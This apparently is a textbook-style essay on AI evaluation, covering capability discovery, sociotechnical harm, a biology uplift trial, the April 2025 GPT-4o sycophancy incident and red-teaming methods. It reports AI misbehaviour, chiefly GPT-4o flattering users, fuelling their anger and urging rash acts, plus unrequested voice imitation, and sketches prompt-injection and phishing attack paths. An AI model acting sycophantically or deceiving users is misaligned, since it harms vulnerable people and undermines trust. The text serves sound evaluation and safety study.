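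In a larger run in October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The 372 results either resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. Most took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

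That is a success rate of about 9%, which would be poor on an ordinary benchmark, but no mathematician had solved any of these 372 problems. The run also required far less prompting than the work on HAWK and AES. The model could already solve most of the 372 with one prompt, and OpenAI learned which ones by trying thousands of problems. The other 3,600 or so are harder to interpret, because one attempt can't show whether the model is unable to solve a problem or needs more time or a different prompt.

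A dangerous skill was discovered in the same way. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies informed the US government and moved up their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

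Testing before release succeeded here partly because the testers knew what to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic skills to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. The skill is also easy to recognise, because an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't. Testers might miss an unusual talent for persuading people to make bad investments, even when reading the transcripts.

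Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the skill isn't limited to one model. Other developers may have models with the same skill and not know it, if they haven't asked the models to try.

### Why people guess wrongly

Most people who use a model ask it a few questions, see how it does, and decide what else to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these judgments and whether the judgments are correct.

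They start by changing the definition of good performance. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions. In practice people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Performance in use is then

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x|f) is the share of questions of kind x that people give to model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An improved model can raise t and still lower the total, if it also leads people to choose questions that it gets wrong.

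In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who tries both may correctly decide that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly decide that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first, used only for arithmetic, gets everything right.

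To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions they didn't change it, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs that would probably change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples in total. People were consistent enough for BERT to predict fairly well when they would revise an estimate. It predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

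The researchers then compared these expectations with the answers of eight models. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also kept track of who was playing which position in a football match but failed on an almost identically worded puzzle.

How well a model matched people's expectations depended on how much mistakes mattered. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca matched worst, at 0.466. For users who would want to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, which came last (0.392 against 0.379). This result is the basis for the claim that a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it.

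The reversal is small, though. With a 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong, and both scores imply that people would have put the model's chance of getting those right at slightly over 60%. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions instead of new human judgments, so a difference of 0.013 could easily be noise. The high confidence in wrong answers, which was similar for all eight models, seems better supported than GPT-4's last place.

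Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that participants saw only one answer before judging, and that people may get better at this as they become familiar with language models. The models have also improved greatly since 2024, but what they find difficult still differs from what people find difficult. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by a researcher working on the problem, gives the example of systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon, where they have to keep track of a long game. We can safely assume that someone with a mathematics degree can add up a bill and play a children's game, but a similar assumption about a model may be wrong. People can also be wrong when they see a model fail at something easy and conclude that it can't do anything difficult.

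### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

If human intuition about difficulty is unreliable, a better theory of difficulty might replace it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for developing such a theory rather than attempting full verification, because a general-purpose system has no specification to verify it against. It describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends only on how winding the road is and another's only on how foggy it is, while the performance of two others follows no simple pattern. An operator can keep the first two away from the conditions they handle badly. This difference matters more for safety than a few extra points of performance, but it can't be seen from the average.

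*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step method for doing this with language models. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

1. Define the scales. There are 18, of which 11 cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each runs from 0, meaning that the task doesn't call on the ability at all, to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5.
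2. Rate the tasks. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, and their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well.
3. Measure the model. The researchers give it all the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this was 4.3.
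4. Predict. A statistical model learns from the ratings and the model's past results, and estimates the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, and the profile shows why. The task demands 4 on the second scale, and the model has only 2.

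Profiles of a model's abilities can explain test results that seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one test meant to measure mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its ability level was about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions on the first test required levels of 2 and 1, while those on the second required about 4 and sometimes 5. Anyone who had seen only one of the scores would have misjudged the model.

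Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions' accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared their predictor with two others that worked from the text of the questions: a fine-tuned Llama model and one based on word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the words. The table gives averages over 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

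| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The predicted probabilities were also close to the true success rates, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. The ratings' advantage grows as the questions get less familiar, which is encouraging because people most need predictions for unfamiliar tasks.

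Predictions for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell further, from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very difficult questions. Predictions for the strongest models were therefore among the least reliable in the hardest test, and those models probably have the most unknown skills.

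This method is best at anticipating hazards that come from a model's failures. A hospital could rate the demands of the calculations it wants a model to do and give those beyond the model's ability to a person. This would help correct the overconfidence that Vafa and colleagues found, since the hospital would no longer have to guess the model's ability from a few good answers.

It might also help identify dangerous skills. Someone could write down several thousand harmful tasks, have a language model rate them, and compare the ratings with a new model's profile to see which tasks the new model could plausibly do. Testers could then reserve expensive elicitation for those tasks. Zhou and colleagues mention guiding red-teaming as a possible use, though they haven't tried it on dangerous tasks. Such a screen would cover far more tasks than anyone can test properly, but only those somebody thought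 to write down.

It probably would not have predicted the cryptographic discoveries of 2026, because its questions all have known answers and those attacks were new to everyone. The questions are also short pieces of text, so the profiles don't measure what a model can do with tools over 60 hours of work. The elicitation gap remains too, because a profile describes the model as the researchers prompted it, and further training or better tools could raise its scores.

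Defining a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time can understate the risk from dangerous tasks. A model with an ability of level 4 will sometimes succeed at level 6, and an attacker who can check the results may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one does. People assessing misuse therefore have to consider tasks well above the model's measured ability, even though it is reliable only on tasks well below that level.

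The scales also measure only whether a model can do a task, not whether it will refuse, deceive its user or behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that can easily write a convincing lie but rarely does would currently have the same profile as one that regularly lies. Zhou and colleagues hope that other researchers will add scales for such tendencies.

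## How people and institutions determine whether a capability causes harm

Even a complete profile of a model's skills and tendencies would not show how much harm the model will do, because harm also depends on who uses it and for what purpose. For example, an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment is routine when a project manager sends it, but a thief could use the same text to commit fraud by hiding malicious software in the attachment.

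Scale and defences matter too. Suppose the thief sends a million of these emails, filters let half of them through, one recipient in 1,000 opens the file, and each victim loses $500. The total loss is

1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 × $500 = $250,000.

If better filters let only 1% through, the loss falls to $5,000, although the model and the email haven't changed.

The sociotechnical view of AI risk considers a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. On this view, harm depends on the model's output, who uses it, for what purpose, at what scale and against what defences, so the same output can cause much more harm in one situation than in another. The model still matters, since a more convincing phishing email will persuade more people to open the attached file. For some outputs, the other four factors may hardly matter, and people disagree about how many such outputs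 there are.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety tests into three layers by how much of the AI system's context they include. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system or come across its output. The systemic impact layer covers effects on larger systems, such as an economy, a health service or the natural environment.

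To test for misinformation at the capability layer, testers can ask a system factual questions and count the false answers, but the count doesn't show whether anyone will believe them. That depends on who is asking, why they want the answer, the medium, and whether the product clearly labels AI-generated content. Researchers therefore have to study people at the human interaction layer. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that people believe false information more readily in a video than in text.

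The concern at the systemic layer is damage to public knowledge or to trust in the media. Such damage depends on how people share information and on whether fact-checking institutions exist. In 2023 an AI-generated image spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that never happened. The US stock market dropped briefly. A test of the image generator could have shown that it produced realistic pictures, but not that newsrooms would report one as fact.

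Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and a result at one may be an early sign of trouble at another. For instance, a system that works less well for one group of users may widen inequality. Some harms are too small to detect in any one person and appear only across a population. Evaluations at the systemic layer are the hardest to use for predicting harm, because social effects are noisy and many can't be measured until after release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies in the meantime.

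### The dispute over model-level safety

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying a context. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to break into accounts or computers. They ran small tests in which language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The danger in such an email is in the attachment or the web page behind the link, which the thief has no reason to show the model. The text itself is harmless. The thief doesn't need a jailbreak, since asking for an email breaks no rule. The developer could prevent this misuse only by training the model to refuse to write emails at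 all, which would also stop marketers and everyone else from using it to write them.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask questions that any bioengineer might ask. Most defences should therefore be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also review its customers' accounts, because hundreds of queries reveal more about a person's intentions than one does.

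Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts a number of these points but maintains that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the setting in which people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful regardless of how they are used, so models should refuse to produce them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then changed their minds because a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, since this has much smaller downsides than blocking all emails.

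That reasoning is about costs, and it can be written as an inequality. Suppose a model can't tell harmful requests of some kind from harmless ones. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B,

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, H is the average harm that refusing a harmful request prevents, and B is the average benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. For sexual images of children, p is practically 1, so the model should refuse whatever the context. If one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, H would have to be about 10,000 times as large as B. This is implausible when thieves can write their own emails and filters catch many of them. O'Keefe's position fits the first case and Narayanan and Kapoor's fits the second.

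The phishing argument also assumes the model has very little information about what the user is doing. A model that carried out a whole attack, from reading the victim's social media profiles to taking over the account and hiding the traces, would have plenty of evidence that something was wrong. This weakens the argument as people give models longer tasks, but doesn't refute it, because attackers could divide the work among separate conversations.

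Biological weapons are a harder case, because p is tiny and H could be enormous. H includes only harm that would not have happened without the model's help, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. They argued in 2024 that the necessary information was already online and that the difficult parts were getting materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Researchers have since tested how much AI helps with the laboratory work.

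### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

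The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally detect dangerous requests. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

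Leading models had already outperformed experts on question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocol development and troubleshooting. People who made predictions for the trial expected AI to help a great deal.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
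| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The actual percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or helping them considerably.

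AI may have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even 2.62 is much lower than someone might expect from a model that beats experts on a written test.

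Participants' records suggest some reasons for the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues think an expert would catch many errors of this kind that a novice might miss. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

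Poor elicitation may explain part of the result, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which counts against the idea that the group just needed to use AI more.

For the inequality above, the trial suggests that a mid-2025 model added only modestly to what a novice could do in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate. The trial didn't test people with professional training, and developers have released much stronger models since. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, so the trial left out some of the difficulty.

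### More code but few more releases

The gap between AI's skill and its effect is easier to see in software, because AI is very good at programming and the available sample is much larger. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards.

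The table gives the combined effect of adopting three kinds of coding tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
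| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most attention goes to the contrast between commits, which rose by 180%, and releases, which rose by 30%. This comparison is slightly unfair because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, since those agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore seems to come from the other two kinds of tool, which raised commits by about 140%, so the gap is still very large.

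The gap widens again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new apps appeared but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to discover them.

The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what to release and prepare it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

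Y = (½A^(−3) + ½P^(−3))^(−1/3).

Y is output, A is the AI-assisted work, P is the human effort at the next stage, and all three start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even if A rises without limit, output rises by no more than 26%.

Criminals face bottlenecks too, so a model that made phishing emails ten times faster to write might hardly increase theft if the thieves were short of people to move the stolen money. But a small effect may grow later. In the same equation, doubling P raises output by 21% when A is 1 and by 83% when A is 2.8. An improvement in AI can therefore seem to make little difference until someone removes the next bottleneck, and testers who examine only the model wouldn't foresee this.

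The study is observational, measures quality only indirectly, and leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. Its figures may also not apply to other fields, because people have taken up generative AI fastest in software.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Models can also behave worse in use than tests suggest. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

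The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those that covered behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly.

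OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers showed that users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Testing with real people doesn't guarantee a correct result. The A/B test, which belongs to Weidinger and colleagues' human interaction layer, measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a new reward, which probably made the flattery worse.

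A chatbot's flattery harms some people more than others. Excessive praise for a limerick is only annoying, but someone in distress may act on encouragement to do something rash. OpenAI noted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. The company linked the flattery to risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not say how many people had been harmed.

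This hazard was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but they had failed to measure it. That is easier to fix than a failure to foresee the problem. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Cascading effects

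OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately may have together produced the sycophancy. OpenAI made all of those changes itself, but in many products the interacting parts belong to several companies.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the process by which the parts of an AI system act on one another's inputs and outputs, so that their effects build up, cancel out or change. In the paper's example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis. This triggers a crisis plan, which a language model uses to write a suitably therapeutic reply. A passing complaint about stress has become a formal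 workplace report, though each part may have worked as its maker intended.

Testing a classifier alone could miss harm that depends on how its output is used. Suppose an employer's chatbot uses a classifier to flag messages from people in crisis. It receives 10,000 messages, 10 of them from people in a real crisis. The classifier catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It is right about 99% of the time, which would look excellent in a test report, but it produces about 100 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones. If a counsellor reads each flagged message first, the false alarms take up some of the counsellor's time. If the system automatically reports each case to the employer, about 100 people may have to explain themselves to their managers.

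A second difficulty is that ownership is divided. One company may supply the model, another the classifier and a third the finished product, while the employee adds personal settings. Each party can usually see and change only its own part. An auditor who tests the finished chatbot may observe the false reports but not learn which part caused them or who should fix it. Publishing the model's weights helps only a little, because the surrounding software can remain hidden.

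A cascade can also pass through people. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a railway operator that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. The ranking affects which applications staff see first, and busy staff may choose from the top of the list. In an overworked department, the same ranking errors would then deprive more applicants of a job than in a department with time to read every application. Holmes and colleagues propose that organisations write down such pathways before choosing tests. The railway operator could do this for its hiring tool, but the developer of the underlying model couldn't do it for every customer.

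### How far anyone tests for social impacts

Most published tests examine the technology alone. When Weidinger and colleagues collected safety evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023, they found few at the human interaction or systemic layers. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar pattern in 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy, taken from 257 papers. Some 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output. (Some measures counted in more than one group.)

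Developers publish even less about social effects than academics do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their model releases and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

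Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside studies averaged 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The developers' average is still low, since it is below the score for a vague mention. Only about 8% of the release reports had anything on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders can't easily fill this gap without information from the companies.

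The average score for reporting on environmental impact also fell, from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The score for reporting on bias was less steady. It fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 1.09 in the next, though each quarter includes only a few models.

These scores measure only what developers publish, and a company may run tests it doesn't disclose. But interviews with 10 representatives of developers suggest that undisclosed tests don't fully explain the scores. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that firms leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others cited a shortage of staff and good methods, which seems a fair excuse for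 gaps in reporting on privacy but not on environmental impact, which developers used to report in detail.

Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power, because these depend on how people use a model. All seven of their subjects concern the model or how it is made. A developer could therefore get a perfect score of 3 on each without publishing anything about whether its users act on bad advice.

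## How red-teaming works and what it has found

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and no developer can write tests in advance for every way a model might misbehave. In red-teaming, testers look for problems that no test covers yet. They may be employees, outside experts, members of the public or other AI models.

Unlike someone running a benchmark, a red-teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next. This lets testers follow up on anything odd, but it makes red-teaming exercises hard to compare with each other. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, points out that benchmarks measure only harms that someone has already defined, while red-teaming can find new ones.

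Red-teaming also overlaps with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. Penetration testers usually know whether they have succeeded, because success means reaching the protected data. AI red-teamers look for ways to break in, but also for failures that involve no intrusion, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to someone in distress. Red-teamers produce a list of problems, which an auditor may use as evidence when judging a developer against stated criteria.

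### From war games to language models

The term "red-teaming" comes from the Cold War, when US military planners ran war games in which a "red" team played the Soviet side and looked for weaknesses in American plans. The idea spread to computer security, and by the 1970s the US Air Force had specialists trying to break into its own computers. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

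The meaning of "red-teaming" widened over time. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term to any organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Its examples included discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse.

Microsoft's testers sometimes act as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, rather than as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse in that case than when an attacker has forced it out of the model. That seems right, since the attacker was at least trying to get that output.

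### Choosing threats, testers and a version of the model

A red-teaming exercise starts with deciding what to look for. OpenAI tries to give each area of testing a set of guiding questions, which Ahmad and colleagues sum up as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, the company prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading images and bias. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers can then add others.

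Microsoft's team starts from the possible damage and works backwards to who could cause it and what weakness they would use. With an assistant that summarises a user's emails, the damage might be malicious software on the user's computer, and the attacker a scammer who can email the user. The scammer would exploit the trouble language models have telling their user's instructions apart from the text they are reading. The team also skips threats that a model is too weak to pose. For instance, a small model that knows only basic chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on knowing what the model can do, which testers can get wrong.

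The threats being tested determine whom to recruit. A team needs biologists for questions about laboratory protocols, and people who know the country's politics for questions about election rumours. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, education, age and location. Its system card for GPT-4o, the document it published about the model's safety, records more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages.

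The organisers then decide which version the testers will use. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Its underlying capabilities, in time to influence training | How safe the product will be, and skills that post-training will add |
| Early model with some safeguards | How well its refusals hold | Filters and other protections around the model |
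| Near-final system before release | How the model and filters work together | Monitoring of users and action against their accounts |
| Released product | How all the protections work together | The chance to fix problems before anyone uses it |

A developer with enough money would test all four. One with a smaller budget has to choose between an early warning and an accurate picture of what users will get. Findings from an early version may also be out of date by release, because the model has become more capable or its safeguards have improved.

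### Probing, judging and repairing

Testers looking for unfamiliar risks often get loose instructions. Others are given a particular threat to investigate and a fixed format for reporting. Testers may work through a programming interface, which lets them send many prompts automatically, or through the consumer product, which shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers to one prompt side by side.

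For each finding, testers usually record the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. The rating is often the hardest part. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a tester who has obtained one harmful answer may not know how often the same prompt would produce it, why that prompt worked, or which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

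Repetition helps with the first of these problems. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, they used prompts that described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. If, for example, 40 of the 50 secretaries were women, the true share would probably be between 67% and 89%, precise enough to establish a strong tendency. But 50 pictures would have only about a 5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 pictures.

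The developer also has to decide whether what red-teamers found breaks its rules. Sometimes red-teaming reveals a gap in those rules, and OpenAI, for example, then has to write a new policy or change its view of how the model should behave.

Microsoft's red team only reports problems, and the product's developers fix them. The company repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models. After each round, testers need to try new prompts as well as the old ones, because a repair may introduce a new weakness elsewhere.

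### How OpenAI turned findings into repeatable tests

GPT-4o can listen to speech and answer aloud. Red-teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, without being asked to. A fraudster could use this behaviour, and it was also a fault in the product, since the assistant was supposed to keep to a preset voice.

OpenAI responded with safeguards and an automated test that detects when the model's voice departs from the preset one. Before this discovery, a test of spoken answers would probably have checked only the words, not the voice. Once the problem was known, OpenAI could test for it in every later version. The testers' recordings, which included a range of voices and accents, also helped the company check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

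Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. For some of these subjects, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably before generating an image. In other tests, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether a different model could decode a message that GPT-4 had encoded.

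Such tests cost little to repeat, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe human red-teaming as expensive and slow. The tests also cover many more prompts than the original testers tried. But prompts written as variations on known failures will mostly reveal similar failures, so a developer still needs people to explore a model when it gains a new ability, such as speech in GPT-4o.

### Experts, crowds and automated testers

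Experts are most useful when an ordinary tester can't tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop biological protocols. Microsoft's team uses language models to grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team has also worked with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or considering self-harm.

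Experts are scarce, though, and they tend to look for the dangers they know from their own field. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge the output. Early access can also give an expert an unfair advantage in research or business.

Crowds can try many more approaches. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues published a second paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, on an experiment at Anthropic. In it, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models of three sizes. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible answers, and at the end rated how successful the attempt had been.

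The researchers compared unmodified models with models made safer in three different ways. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Models that generated several answers and returned the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they were evasive. Other people who reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, so the success rates depend considerably on who rates them.

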